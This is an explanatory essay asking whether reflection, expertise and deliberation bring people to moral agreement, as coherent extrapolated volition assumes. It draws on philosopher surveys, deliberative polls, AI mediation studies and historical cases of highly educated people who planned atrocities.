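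| Question | Yes | No | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is moral realism true? | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| Should a bystander divert the trolley, killing one to save five? | 63% | 13% | 23% |
| Should someone push a man off a bridge to save the five? | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Is abortion in the first trimester permissible? | 82% | 13% | 5% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | 18% | 75% | 7% |

On eating meat, 48% said it was permissible in ordinary circumstances and 45% said it wasn't.

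Philosophers disagree most about the general theory meant to explain these answers. Consequentialists judge acts by their results. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. Virtue ethics had 37% support, deontology 32% and consequentialism 31%, and some philosophers accepted more than one. Among those who chose exactly one of the three, a random pair would disagree about 66% of the time, compared with 67% if everyone had picked a theory at random.

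This is a serious problem for the hope that reflection leads to one correct theory. It is less serious for CEV, which needs people to agree about what to do, not why. Philosophers with different theories agree fairly well about abortion and capital punishment. But they also tend to lean the same way politically (53% favoured socialism and about 30% capitalism), so their agreement may not come from philosophical argument.

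The remaining disagreement about abortion partly supports the argument from factual mistakes. Belief in God correlated at −0.65 with the view that abortion is permissible. If idealised philosophers agreed about whether God exists, many, though not all, might also come to agree about abortion.

Philosophers' views on ethics changed little over eleven years of further argument. In comparable departments, support for moral realism rose from 56% to 60%. The share who chose only deontology fell from 26% to 22.5%, the share who chose only consequentialism fell from 24% to 21%, and virtue ethics stayed at 18%. More people gave some other answer, partly because the 2020 survey made it easier to accept several views at once. Among people who answered both surveys, support for most views changed by less than two percentage points. Bourget and Chalmers infer from this that philosophers seldom change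 their minds, though the totals would also stay stable if many people switched in opposite directions.

### Do specialists agree more?

Most of these philosophers do not work on ethics. If studying a moral question leads people to the same answer, specialists should disagree with one another less than other philosophers do. The next table compares the two groups on questions where their answers differed by more than chance would explain. It leaves out people who gave some other answer. For the questions on genetic engineering and meat, the specialists work in applied ethics. For the rest, they work in normative ethics, the study of general moral theories.

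| Claim | Specialists who accept it | Others who accept it | Chance that two specialists disagree | Chance that two others disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | 88% | 82% | 21% | 29% |
| Push the man | 24% | 29% | 37% | 42% |
| Morality rests on general principles | 76% | 59% | 37% | 49% |
| Human genetic engineering is permissible | 83% | 76% | 28% | 37% |
| Eating meat is permissible | 41% | 55% | 48% | 49% |
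| Deontology | 49% | 37% | 50% | 47% |

Specialists agree somewhat more about the trolley cases, genetic engineering and the role of principles. They agree no more about eating meat, and slightly less about deontology. This modestly supports convergence on particular questions, if studying ethics caused the difference.

Studying ethics may not have caused ethicists' views, because some people choose their specialism based on what they already believe. Among philosophers of religion who took a side, 78% believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Few people would conclude from this that studying religion for long enough makes most philosophers religious. People who already trust general principles may likewise be more attracted to moral theory.

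### The order of the cases

Expertise should at least make moral judgements less dependent on accidents, such as which of two cases a person thinks about first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by giving philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral cases in different orders. The order shifted all three groups' judgements by similar amounts.

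The order in which philosophers saw the cases also seemed to change their principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. This would explain why a bystander may divert the trolley but not push the man. Of the philosophers who saw the cases in one order, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw them in the other.

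Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for a level of expertise that would remove the effect. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 other academics. Everyone judged one case of diverting a runaway boxcar and another of either pushing someone in front of it or dropping them there through a trapdoor. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), diverting the boxcar averaged 3.2 when people saw that case first and 4.2 when they saw it second. Philosophers shifted about as much as the other academics.

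Specialists in ethics showed no sign of being less affected by the order of the cases. When the diverting case came first, 26% of them rated both cases the same, compared with 56% when it came second. For other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%, though the specialists' larger shift could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a settled opinion also showed no sign of being less affected. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, and the order affected them just as much.

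The wording of a case had an even larger effect. In one case, 800 people will die of a disease unless officials act. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. The first programme can also be described as one in which 600 people die. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 79% when they were described as deaths. Philosophers who claimed expertise on this effect were no less prone to it.

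These experiments show, on a small scale, the same path dependence as simulations of reflective equilibrium, but they do not show that it lasts. In the 2015 study, the order of the cases no longer detectably affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect (59% accepted it in one order and 62% in the other). Fifteen seconds is also a very short time to reflect, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that the best-known writers on the trolley problem would change their answers so easily.

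The same effect may explain an apparent change of opinion between the PhilPapers surveys. Of the philosophers who took a side, 90% would divert the trolley in 2009 and 85% in 2020. But only the 2020 survey asked about pushing the man. Among those who would not push him, 84% would divert the trolley if asked about diverting first, but only 67% if asked about pushing first. The extra question could therefore account for most of the fall.

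### How ethicists behave

Moral agreement would be of limited use if people did not act on it. Philosophers are split almost evenly, 41% to 39%, on whether sincerely judging an act wrong always brings some motivation to avoid it. One way to look for evidence is to study how ethicists behave.

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, surveyed 198 professors of ethics, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight issues, including voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, giving blood, donating to charity and answering students' emails. The ethicists held themselves and others to somewhat stricter standards. But Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, reports that they did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any issue. Their conduct matched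 their stated views most closely on voting and least closely on charity.

The researchers could check what people did on some of these matters. They sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students. Ethicists answered 62% of them and professors outside philosophy answered 58%, a difference that chance could explain. BioEdge reports that professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of students' emails answered about 64% of the researchers' emails.

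Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again had stricter standards but behaved much like their colleagues, except that they were more likely to be vegetarian. Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* doubts that such studies can settle how ethical ethicists are, and answering emails is a narrow test of character. The studies also cannot show how the same people would have behaved without studying ethics. Still, they don't support the idea that years of moral reflection reliably make people act better, which matters most for plans to give power to enhanced people.

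### A class on eating meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether studying ethics changes behaviour by giving different lessons to two groups of students, 1,332 in all, from four large philosophy classes at a Californian university. About half read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, discussed the argument for 50 minutes, and could watch a video with footage of factory farms. The others did the same with material on giving to charity. Singer and Cokelet predicted that the first group would buy less meat. Schwitzgebel, who knew how little ethicists' behaviour differed from other people's, predicted no detectable change.

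Schwitzgebel was wrong about the class's effect on what students bought. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, the figure was 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and still 52% among the others. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports that meat purchases showed no sign of returning to their old level during the two months of data.

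The lesson may have worked without the argument persuading anyone. Vegetarians led all the discussions of meat, and some told students about their own diets. No assigned reading defended eating meat, although the teachers raised objections in class. Scientific American reports that Schwitzgebel thinks social influence probably mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors give reason a larger role. The three researchers later taught the same article to 730 students but showed the video to only half of them, as they describe in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. They also cite a 2020 study by Jalil and colleagues in which students bought less meat after a similar lesson.

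The class changed behaviour but did not make students agree with each other more. In a questionnaire about a week later, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. Two students picked at random from the meat group would therefore disagree on that claim about 49% of the time, compared with 41% in the other group. More lessons might eventually reduce disagreement, but nobody knows whether the students who remained unconvinced would be as easy to persuade.

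### Why do philosophers still disagree?

A defender of convergence can say that philosophers disagree because the profession rewards it, since objections are easier to publish than agreement. The PhilPapers surveys were anonymous by default and still found an almost even split between the main moral theories, which suggests that the disagreement isn't only a public performance. However, the profession might also attract people who enjoy disagreement, or train them to look for it sincerely. To test that, researchers would need to compare philosophers with people who had thought about ethics for just as long without making a career of it.

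The choice of questions also makes philosophers look more divided than they are. Nobody surveys them on whether it is wrong to torture children for fun, because the answer is too obvious. The surveys are still a good guide to how well reflection has settled the questions that people find hard.

Others object that philosophers are too few and too alike to represent humanity. In the 2020 survey, 56% of respondents worked in the United States, about 80% belonged to the analytic tradition that dominates English-speaking philosophy, and nearly 80% were men. If people with similar backgrounds tend to think alike, a more representative group should disagree more. Some evidence supports this, as younger philosophers were more likely to favour veganism (a correlation of 0.27 with year of birth) and women were slightly less likely to approve of eating meat. The objection therefore casts more doubt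 on philosophers' agreement about abortion than on their disagreement about moral theory.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the future of intelligence, suggests a more hopeful explanation in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thinks human brains may be badly suited to philosophy, and compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, philosophers should also disagree about questions that have nothing to do with values, and they do. For example, 52% think the mind is physical and 32% think it is not. The experiments on order and wording also fit his suggestion. Philosophers tend to do better than other people on short tests where the obvious answer is wrong, but this skill does not seem to protect their moral judgements from the effects of order and wording.

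Bostrom's suggestion also implies that more capable minds should eventually agree on questions that have a correct answer. Specialist knowledge is a weak substitute for ability, and its effects are mixed. On Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, two specialists in decision theory who take a side will disagree about 35% of the time, compared with 50% for other philosophers. But specialists in logic disagree more than others about whether the standard system of logic is correct (50% compared with 39%). Neither result shows what a far more capable mind would conclude, and moral questions may not have a single answer. If human brains are too weak for philosophy, neither the disagreement among philosophers nor their agreement about capital punishment is good evidence of whether better minds would agree.

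## Does informed discussion bring people to agreement?

CEV depends partly on what happens when very different people talk to each other, because it is based on what people would want if they had "grown up farther together". The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers bring strangers together, give them the same information, and survey them before and after they discuss it. Philosophers and students don't provide this evidence, because philosophers mostly argue with other philosophers, and students gain knowledge and friends at the same time.

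### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin has organised many of these experiments, which he calls deliberative polls. They usually follow these steps:

1. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public and survey their opinions before giving them any information.
2. Participants receive a briefing that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people with opposing views checks it for balance.
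3. Participants meet for a long weekend and talk in small groups, which the organisers put together at random. A moderator makes sure they consider both sides and doesn't reveal any opinion.
4. Each group agrees on questions for panels of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants answer the first survey again in confidence.

Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without the briefing or the discussions. The small groups don't vote or try to reach a joint decision, which reduces the pressure to conform.

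*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, a poll that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. Another 844 people formed the control group. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Democrats and Republicans were extremely polarised on 26 of these, with majorities of the two parties on opposite sides and at least 15% of each party giving the most extreme rating. The table shows the average ratings for four of the 26.

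| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 | 4.14, 2.16 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87, 1.84 | 7.52, 5.72 | 5.65, 3.88 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08, 7.94 | 3.49, 2.96 | 4.59, 4.98 |

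The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. On refugees and bonds, the gap shrank because both parties moved in the same direction and one moved further than the other.

People who start at 0 or 10 can only move inwards, so some of them would look more moderate in a second survey even if nothing had happened in between. The control group had the same room to move and hardly changed, so this cannot explain most of the result. The starting point does matter when people report the result, however. Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* says that all 26 proposals showed significant depolarisation, but that is true only of participants who began at the extremes. Among party members in general, 20 proposals showed significant depolarisation relative to the control group. On the 21 proposals that had not been extremely polarised, the parties moved significantly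 closer on only five.

Participants also came to like the opposing party more. On a scale of warmth, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The most extreme participants warmed more than the moderates. Warmer feelings could make disagreements easier to live with, but people can like their opponents and still want different things.

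### Was it the talking?

In earlier deliberative polls that separated the effects of information and discussion, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all, so discussion seems to matter. But people also learn facts from conversation, and they may read a briefing more carefully if they expect to discuss it with strangers. In Dallas, many participants talked about relatives or acquaintances who were living in the country illegally. Undocumented immigrants could not take part, because the organisers invited only registered voters.

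Much of the change was probably in people's views about how to achieve their goals, rather than in the goals themselves. Democrats who turned against expensive proposals mentioned the national debt, and those who had favoured a $15 minimum wage heard from people in other parts of the country that a single national figure would ignore local differences. These Democrats may have cared about poor workers as much as before. Republicans who became more willing to admit refugees may have come to care more about them, or may have learned something about who refugees are. Survey questions about policies alone can't distinguish these explanations.

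The changes in opinion also mostly faded. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same people again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend. They combined the answers to the 26 polarised proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The average score on immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, then rose to 4.01 by July. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell to 4.34. Compared with the control group, the weekend seems to have had no lasting effect on policy views. Participants still differed from the control group in how they voted a year later, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement.

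Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll can still advise a government, because it records what people think while the arguments are fresh. Fishkin remains optimistic about its effect on polarisation too, as he explains in *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive — It's Empirical* (2025). But convergence requires people to keep their new views, or at least to return to them whenever they reflect. Participants went home to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign, which may have pulled them back to their old views. If so, people who really grew up together might stay closer. But the new opinions might have faded anyway. Researchers could find out by having some groups keep meeting for a year.

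### Agreeing about what the disagreement is

Discussion may help people see a question in the same way even when it doesn't bring them to the same answer. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, using data from nine deliberative polls. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla must choose between coal, gas and wind power for their town.

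| | Ranking before discussion | Ranking after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Coal, gas, wind | Coal, gas, wind |
| Ben | Gas, wind, coal | Gas, wind, coal |
| Carla | Wind, coal, gas | Wind, gas, coal |

Before the discussion, majority voting gives no stable answer. Ana and Carla prefer coal to gas, Ana and Ben prefer gas to wind, and Ben and Carla prefer wind to coal. Whichever option the town chooses, two of the three people would rather have another one.

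They then talk, and realise that the options form a line. Coal is the cheapest and dirtiest, wind is the most expensive and cleanest, and gas is in between on both. Carla, who cares most about clean air, had thought gas was nearly as dirty as coal. Once she learns that it isn't, she ranks it second. Ben and Carla now prefer gas to coal, and Ana and Ben prefer gas to wind, so gas wins both votes. The town has a stable choice, although all three still have different favourites.

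Everyone's ranking is now single-peaked, meaning each person has a favourite point on the line and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. List and colleagues measured how close a group comes to this by finding the largest share of people whose rankings all fit the same line. In the example, that share rises from two-thirds to 1. They measured agreement separately, by squaring each option's share of first choices and adding the results. This gives 1 if everyone has the same favourite and 1/3 if three options are equally popular, so it stays at 1/3 for Ana, Ben and Carla.

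The real groups showed a similar pattern. Across 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas and whether Australia should become a republic, the share of people whose rankings fitted one line rose by an average of 0.10. Agreement about the best option rose on only four issues, and on average it fell by 0.05. The share whose rankings fitted one line rose more among people who knew more at the end of the weekend (0.15 on average) than among those who knew less (0.05), which suggests that the better informed were not just copying the rankings of politicians they liked.

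The improvement came on issues people had not thought much about before. On the three best-known issues, the average change was almost zero, perhaps because people had already heard the arguments and arranged the options in their minds. If so, further discussion of famous moral disputes may not bring people much closer to a shared line.

A single line can also leave out something that matters. If Ben opposes wind turbines because the proposed hill is sacred to him, a line from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive can't represent his objection. The group could make his ranking fit by persuading him to ignore the hill, but this would not show that he had been wrong to care about it. Agreeing on how to describe a choice helps people find a compromise, but they can agree on the description without their final values becoming more alike.

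### Talking with people who already agree

Deliberative polls bring together people with different opinions. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie instead put 63 people in Colorado into like-minded groups, some from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and others from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Each group discussed same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and global warming. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative. In the working paper version, Sunstein and colleagues report that opinions within the groups became more alike, while the division between the two cities grew significantly.

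Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even the opinions participants gave anonymously became more extreme and more similar. People might exaggerate in front of their neighbours to conform, but that alone does not explain the shift.

Sunstein has suggested two causes. People compare themselves with others in the group and adjust their views to fit in. They also hear an unbalanced set of arguments. Suppose five people in Boulder each know three good arguments for a climate treaty and one against it, and they mostly know different arguments. By the end of a meeting, each may have heard a dozen arguments for the treaty and only four against. People can reasonably become more confident after hearing new arguments, but not if they forget that five people in Colorado Springs could have produced a dozen arguments against the treaty.

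Who talks to whom can determine whether discussion brings people's opinions closer together. Imagine six people whose opinions on a ten-point scale are 1, 3, 5, 5, 7 and 9, with a standard deviation of 2.6. If the three lowest talk only to one another and settle on 2, and the three highest settle on 8, each group is unanimous but the overall standard deviation rises to 3. Suppose instead that the people at 1, 5 and 9 form one group and those at 3, 5 and 7 form the other. If each group settles on its average, all six end up at 5.

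*Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, describes the hope that discussion moves people towards the attitudes they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Those attitudes are close to what Yudkowsky wants an AI to work out. But discussion can also make a group's opinions less varied or push its average towards an extreme merely because of how people behave in groups. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show that a group's members have reflected well.

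An AI that predicted how humanity would grow up together would face this problem on a much larger scale. Nobody can talk to eight billion people, so the AI would have to decide who met whom, in what order, and for how long. Random mixing would break up religious and cultural communities whose members want to think things through together, even though it looks like the fairest choice. Letting people choose their own company would respect that wish, but might produce results more like those in Colorado than those in Dallas.

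### An AI that writes joint statements

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe the "Habermas Machine", an AI system that helps small groups look for agreement. They tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Groups usually had five people, who each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted many group statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and used those predictions to simulate an election to choose among the drafts. Participants ranked the selected drafts and criticised the winner, and the system then wrote revised versions.

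People preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their positions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement within a group as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. When 372 other people read and rated one another's opinions without any mediation, their agreement did not change.

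But many people endorsed a group statement without thinking they had changed their minds. Participants said in 60% of rounds that their view had not changed, and in 30% that it had moved closer to the group's. In 67% of rounds, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. Some may have changed their minds without noticing, but others probably found that the statement included their view or put it better than they had. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement they partly disagree with because they consider the process fair.

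Suppose Ana and Ben both sign a statement that the town should restore the wetland if the work is cheap and likely to succeed. Ana may sign because she loves birds, and Ben because the conditions protect his taxes. To find out whether Ben has come to care more about birds, someone could later ask him about a costlier project to save a different bird colony. If he accepted the statement but cares no more about birds than before, he has no reason to support the new project.

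The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. On five of nine questions, they found some evidence that the groups' opinions moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, which lowers the chance that two randomly chosen people are on different sides from 48% to 37.5%. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, which raises that chance from 48% to 50%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change.

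A later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, examines how to make such a system fair. One difficulty is choosing a rule for combining people's preferences. Suppose four people rate one statement 9 out of 10 and a fifth rates it 2, while all five rate another statement 6. A rule that maximises average approval picks the first statement, and a rule that protects the least satisfied person picks the second. Researchers tried both kinds of rule in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. The group's "common ground" can therefore change with the choice of rule, even if nobody's values change.

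### Which values do people consider wiser?

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to find agreement about values more directly. Participants described values they thought should guide a decision, and the researchers recorded each one on a card. Participants also judged whether one value was wiser than another in a particular situation. When they broadly agreed that one was wiser, the researchers drew an arrow to its card from the other. The researchers called the result a moral graph and used it to train an AI model.

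They picked the winning values with PageRank, a method that ranks a web page higher if other highly ranked pages link to it. Suppose a friend asks for advice, and five people favour telling the friend what to do, three favour giving the facts, and two favour helping the friend work out what they care about. Telling the friend what to do would win a simple vote. But if people broadly agree that giving the facts is wiser than giving orders, and that helping the friend reflect is wiser still, the arrows lead to helping the friend reflect, which can win even though it is the least popular value.

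This comes closer to what convergence requires than a joint statement does, because people compare the values themselves and may recognise one as better than their own. But the method also passes support along the arrows. Someone who thinks giving facts is wiser than giving orders counts indirectly in favour of helping the friend reflect, even if they have never compared giving facts with helping the friend reflect and would deny that the latter is wiser. People can also call a value wiser without adopting it, as many people admire generosity without being generous. And if people in one culture see a move from obedience to independence as growing wiser, while people in another see the reverse, the arrows will point both ways. Combining them would still produce a ranking, but it would not show that the two cultures agreed.

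## Why did highly educated people plan and commit atrocities?

The people in these experiments had almost no power over anyone else. Plans to trust wiser people with large decisions depend on how such people act when they have great power. Many intelligent and educated people have used power to commit atrocities, and historians know enough about some of them to ask what their education contributed.

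### Lawyers in the security police

From September 1939, the Reich Security Main Office (RSHA) united Nazi Germany's secret police, criminal police and SS intelligence service. It organised much of the murder of Europe's Jews. The historian Michael Wildt traced the lives of 221 of its leaders. About two-thirds had university degrees and nearly a third had doctorates, according to the Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team's *The Evolution, Structure, & Membership of the RSHA*. More than half of the graduates had studied law or political science, and about 22% had studied humanities such as history and German literature.

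Few of these men worked only at desks. *Generation of the Unbound* (2002), a summary of Wildt's research, says it is hard to find a leader who did not serve in an Einsatzkommando. These were sections of the Einsatzgruppen, mobile units that followed the German army east and shot Jews, Communist officials and other civilians. Reviewing Wildt's book in *Besprechungen und Anzeigen*, Behrends (2003) mentions Erich Ehrlinger, a lawyer who took up a gun himself at Babi Yar, a ravine in Kyiv.

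Otto Ohlendorf studied law at Leipzig, Göttingen and Pavia, then worked at an economics institute in Kiel, according to the National WWII Museum's *Otto Ohlendorf, Einsatzgruppe D, and the ‘Holocaust by Bullets’*. At Nuremberg in 1946, he calmly admitted responsibility for the murder of 90,000 people by the Einsatzgruppe he led. Otto Rasch, who had two doctorates, led another. EHRI's *Rasch Otto*, an entry in a Holocaust research archive, records that he ordered the massacre at Babi Yar on 29 and 30 September 1941. The killers counted 33,771 Jews shot in those two days.

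American prosecutors later tried Ohlendorf and other commanders for killing about one million people, according to the official record in the Legal Tools database. Eight of the defendants were lawyers and one was a university professor, according to the judgment reproduced on the history website PHDN. These numbers don't show how educated the killers were in general. Earl explains in *The Nuremberg SS-Einsatzgruppen Trial, 1945-1958* that prosecutors chose defendants using evidence that American researchers had sometimes found by accident.

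On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior officials met at a villa on the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. *The Participants*, by Jasch and Kreutzmüller, reports that ten had been to university and eight had doctorates. It adds that a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is today. The officials did not discuss whether to carry out the plan, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum.

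Education mainly gave the men at the Wannsee Conference rank, since a law degree was a normal route into the senior civil service. It also taught them to draft decrees and coordinate ministries. Some also found a justification at university, though more in student politics than in lectures. Many had been radical activists who thought a leader proved himself right by succeeding. But Heinrich Müller, the head of the secret police, also attended the conference, and he had not finished high school.

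### German physicians

Medical training contributed more directly to the killing. *The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* (Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) describes Aktion T4, a programme in which directors of psychiatric institutions filled in questionnaires about their patients and about 40 medical experts used the answers to choose whom to kill. Staff at six killing centres then gassed at least 70,273 people between January 1940 and August 1941. Elsewhere, doctors and nurses killed patients by starving them or giving them drug overdoses. In total, including massacres by SS units in the east, the Nazis murdered at least 230,000 patients.

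Doctors knew how to make murder look like illness. On the special wards for disabled children, overdoses of sedatives often caused pneumonia, which staff could record as the cause of death. Medicine also supplied a justification in eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Eugenics had respected supporters in many countries, and the German sterilisation law of 1933 drew partly on an American model. Doctors sat as judges on the courts that applied the law, and at least 310,000 people were forcibly sterilised.

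These doctors had been taught ethics. From 1939, Germany required every medical student to take a course that included it, and was one of the first countries to do so. The course taught that the flourishing of the German people came before everything else, and that doctors should judge patients by their genetic, racial and economic worth.

Irmfried Eberl, an Austrian doctor, ran two of the killing centres, where staff murdered more than 23,000 patients under him. In 1942, he became the first commander of the Treblinka extermination camp. About 280,000 Jews died there in six weeks before his superiors dismissed him for failing to meet their expectations.

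Czech and colleagues found that nobody forced psychiatrists to take part, and that some declined without apparent consequences. Many doctors in private practice also didn't report patients for sterilisation, and historians know of no case in which one suffered for it. Persecuted Jewish doctors, many of whom had trained at the same universities, kept treating patients in ghettos and camps. Medical training made the killing easier to carry out and to excuse, but doctors could still choose whether to use their skills to kill or to treat.

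### Unit 731

Shiro Ishii, an army doctor with a doctorate from Kyoto Imperial University, led Unit 731, a Japanese research unit near Harbin in occupied China that developed biological weapons from the mid-1930s until 1945. Its staff included scientists from Japan's best medical schools. They infected prisoners with plague, anthrax and cholera, and cut some open while they were still alive. Hisato Yoshimura, a physiologist who later became president of a medical university, froze prisoners' limbs to compare ways of thawing them.

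Kiyoshi Kawashima, a medical officer who had headed a division of Unit 731, estimated at a Soviet trial in 1949 that at least 3,000 prisoners had died there. The Soviet Union used the trial as propaganda, but later testimony from other members of the unit supports much of the evidence. The unit also dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese cities, and historians' estimates of the deaths from such attacks vary widely.

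In this case, scientific training mattered mainly for the technical skill it provided. A brutal but untrained officer would not have known how to cultivate plague bacteria or breed infected fleas. The training contributed less to the staff's justification, which came mostly from the war and from contempt for the prisoners, whom they called "logs".

The scientists seem to have known that others would condemn them. Some published their results in medical journals and described the human subjects as monkeys. After the war, the United States protected Ishii and his colleagues from prosecution in return for their data. In 1947, an American scientist who had interviewed them thought the data were worth having, even though he reported that scruples about human experimentation would have prevented his own laboratories from obtaining such information.

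### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. An earlier sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto had killed eight. Shoko Asahara, the cult's leader, had no university education and could not have made the gas himself. He relied on Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, and Hideo Murai, who had studied astrophysics. One of the five men who released the gas on the trains was a heart surgeon, and the others had studied physics or engineering.

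Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011). They describe how the cult achieved much less with biological weapons than with chemical ones. Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in virology, led attempts to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax. The cult tried to spread both but caused no known deaths, partly because its anthrax came from a harmless strain used in vaccines. The attacks required scientific education, but that education didn't guarantee that they would work.

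Asahara also gave the scientists high rank because of their training. He organised the cult like a government and put them in charge of its ministries. The justification for the murders came from Asahara, not from anything the scientists had learned about chemistry or physics. He taught that killing people could save them from accumulating bad karma and send them to a better rebirth.

Ikuo Hayashi, the surgeon, later told the court that on the train he had thought that his work as a doctor was to save lives, and that the woman in front of him would die if he released the sarin. He released it anyway. Like Yudkowsky's Fred, he was ready to kill against his own moral beliefs.

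### Intelligence tests at Nuremberg

Degrees are an imperfect measure of intelligence, but there is also some direct evidence. In 1945, Gustave Gilbert, an American army psychologist, gave an intelligence test to 21 leading Nazis awaiting trial at Nuremberg. The scores he published in *Nuremberg Diary* (1947) ranged from 106 to 143, with an average of 128, which about 3% of people reach.

| Defendant | Role | IQ | Verdict |
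|---|---|---|---|
| Hjalmar Schacht | Economics minister | 143 | Acquitted |
| Arthur Seyss-Inquart | Ruler of the occupied Netherlands | 141 | Death |
| Hermann Göring | Head of the air force | 138 | Death |
| Albert Speer | Armaments minister | 128 | 20 years in prison |
| Ernst Kaltenbrunner | Head of the RSHA from 1943 | 113 | Death |
| Julius Streicher | Publisher of an antisemitic newspaper | 106 | Death |

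The exact numbers deserve little weight. Gilbert used a German adaptation of an American test, and its scoring adjusted for age, which raised the results of older men such as Schacht, who was 68. The defendants were also mostly ministers, generals and admirals, and people in such positions tend to score well under any government. Gilbert could not test Hitler, Himmler or Heydrich, who were already dead.

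The three men the court acquitted had an average score of 136, compared with 126 for the eleven it sentenced to death. Fourteen people are far too few to show that intelligence made anyone less guilty, and the court judged legal responsibility, which depended on the posts they had held. But the scores do show that intelligent people could run such a regime.

### Would knowing more have stopped them?

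If moral disagreement comes mostly from factual mistakes, learning the truth should have changed these people's minds. Some of them did hold false beliefs. At the Einsatzgruppen trial, the judges quoted SS general Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski's explanation for the killings, in a document published by Harvard Law School. He said that for decades people had heard that Slavs were inferior and that Jews were "not even human". Someone who sincerely believed this, and believed that Jews were plotting to destroy Germany, might have wanted something different after learning that both beliefs were false.

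The murder of patients is harder to explain by false factual beliefs. Nazi doctors made false claims about heredity, but Czech and colleagues report that heredity mattered less than presumed productivity when the doctors chose whom to kill. Patients who could work were the most likely to survive. A doctor who learned that a patient's illness was not hereditary would still have had the same reason to send the patient to the gas chamber. He would have had to give up the belief that a person's right to live depended on being useful, which no discovery in genetics could disprove.

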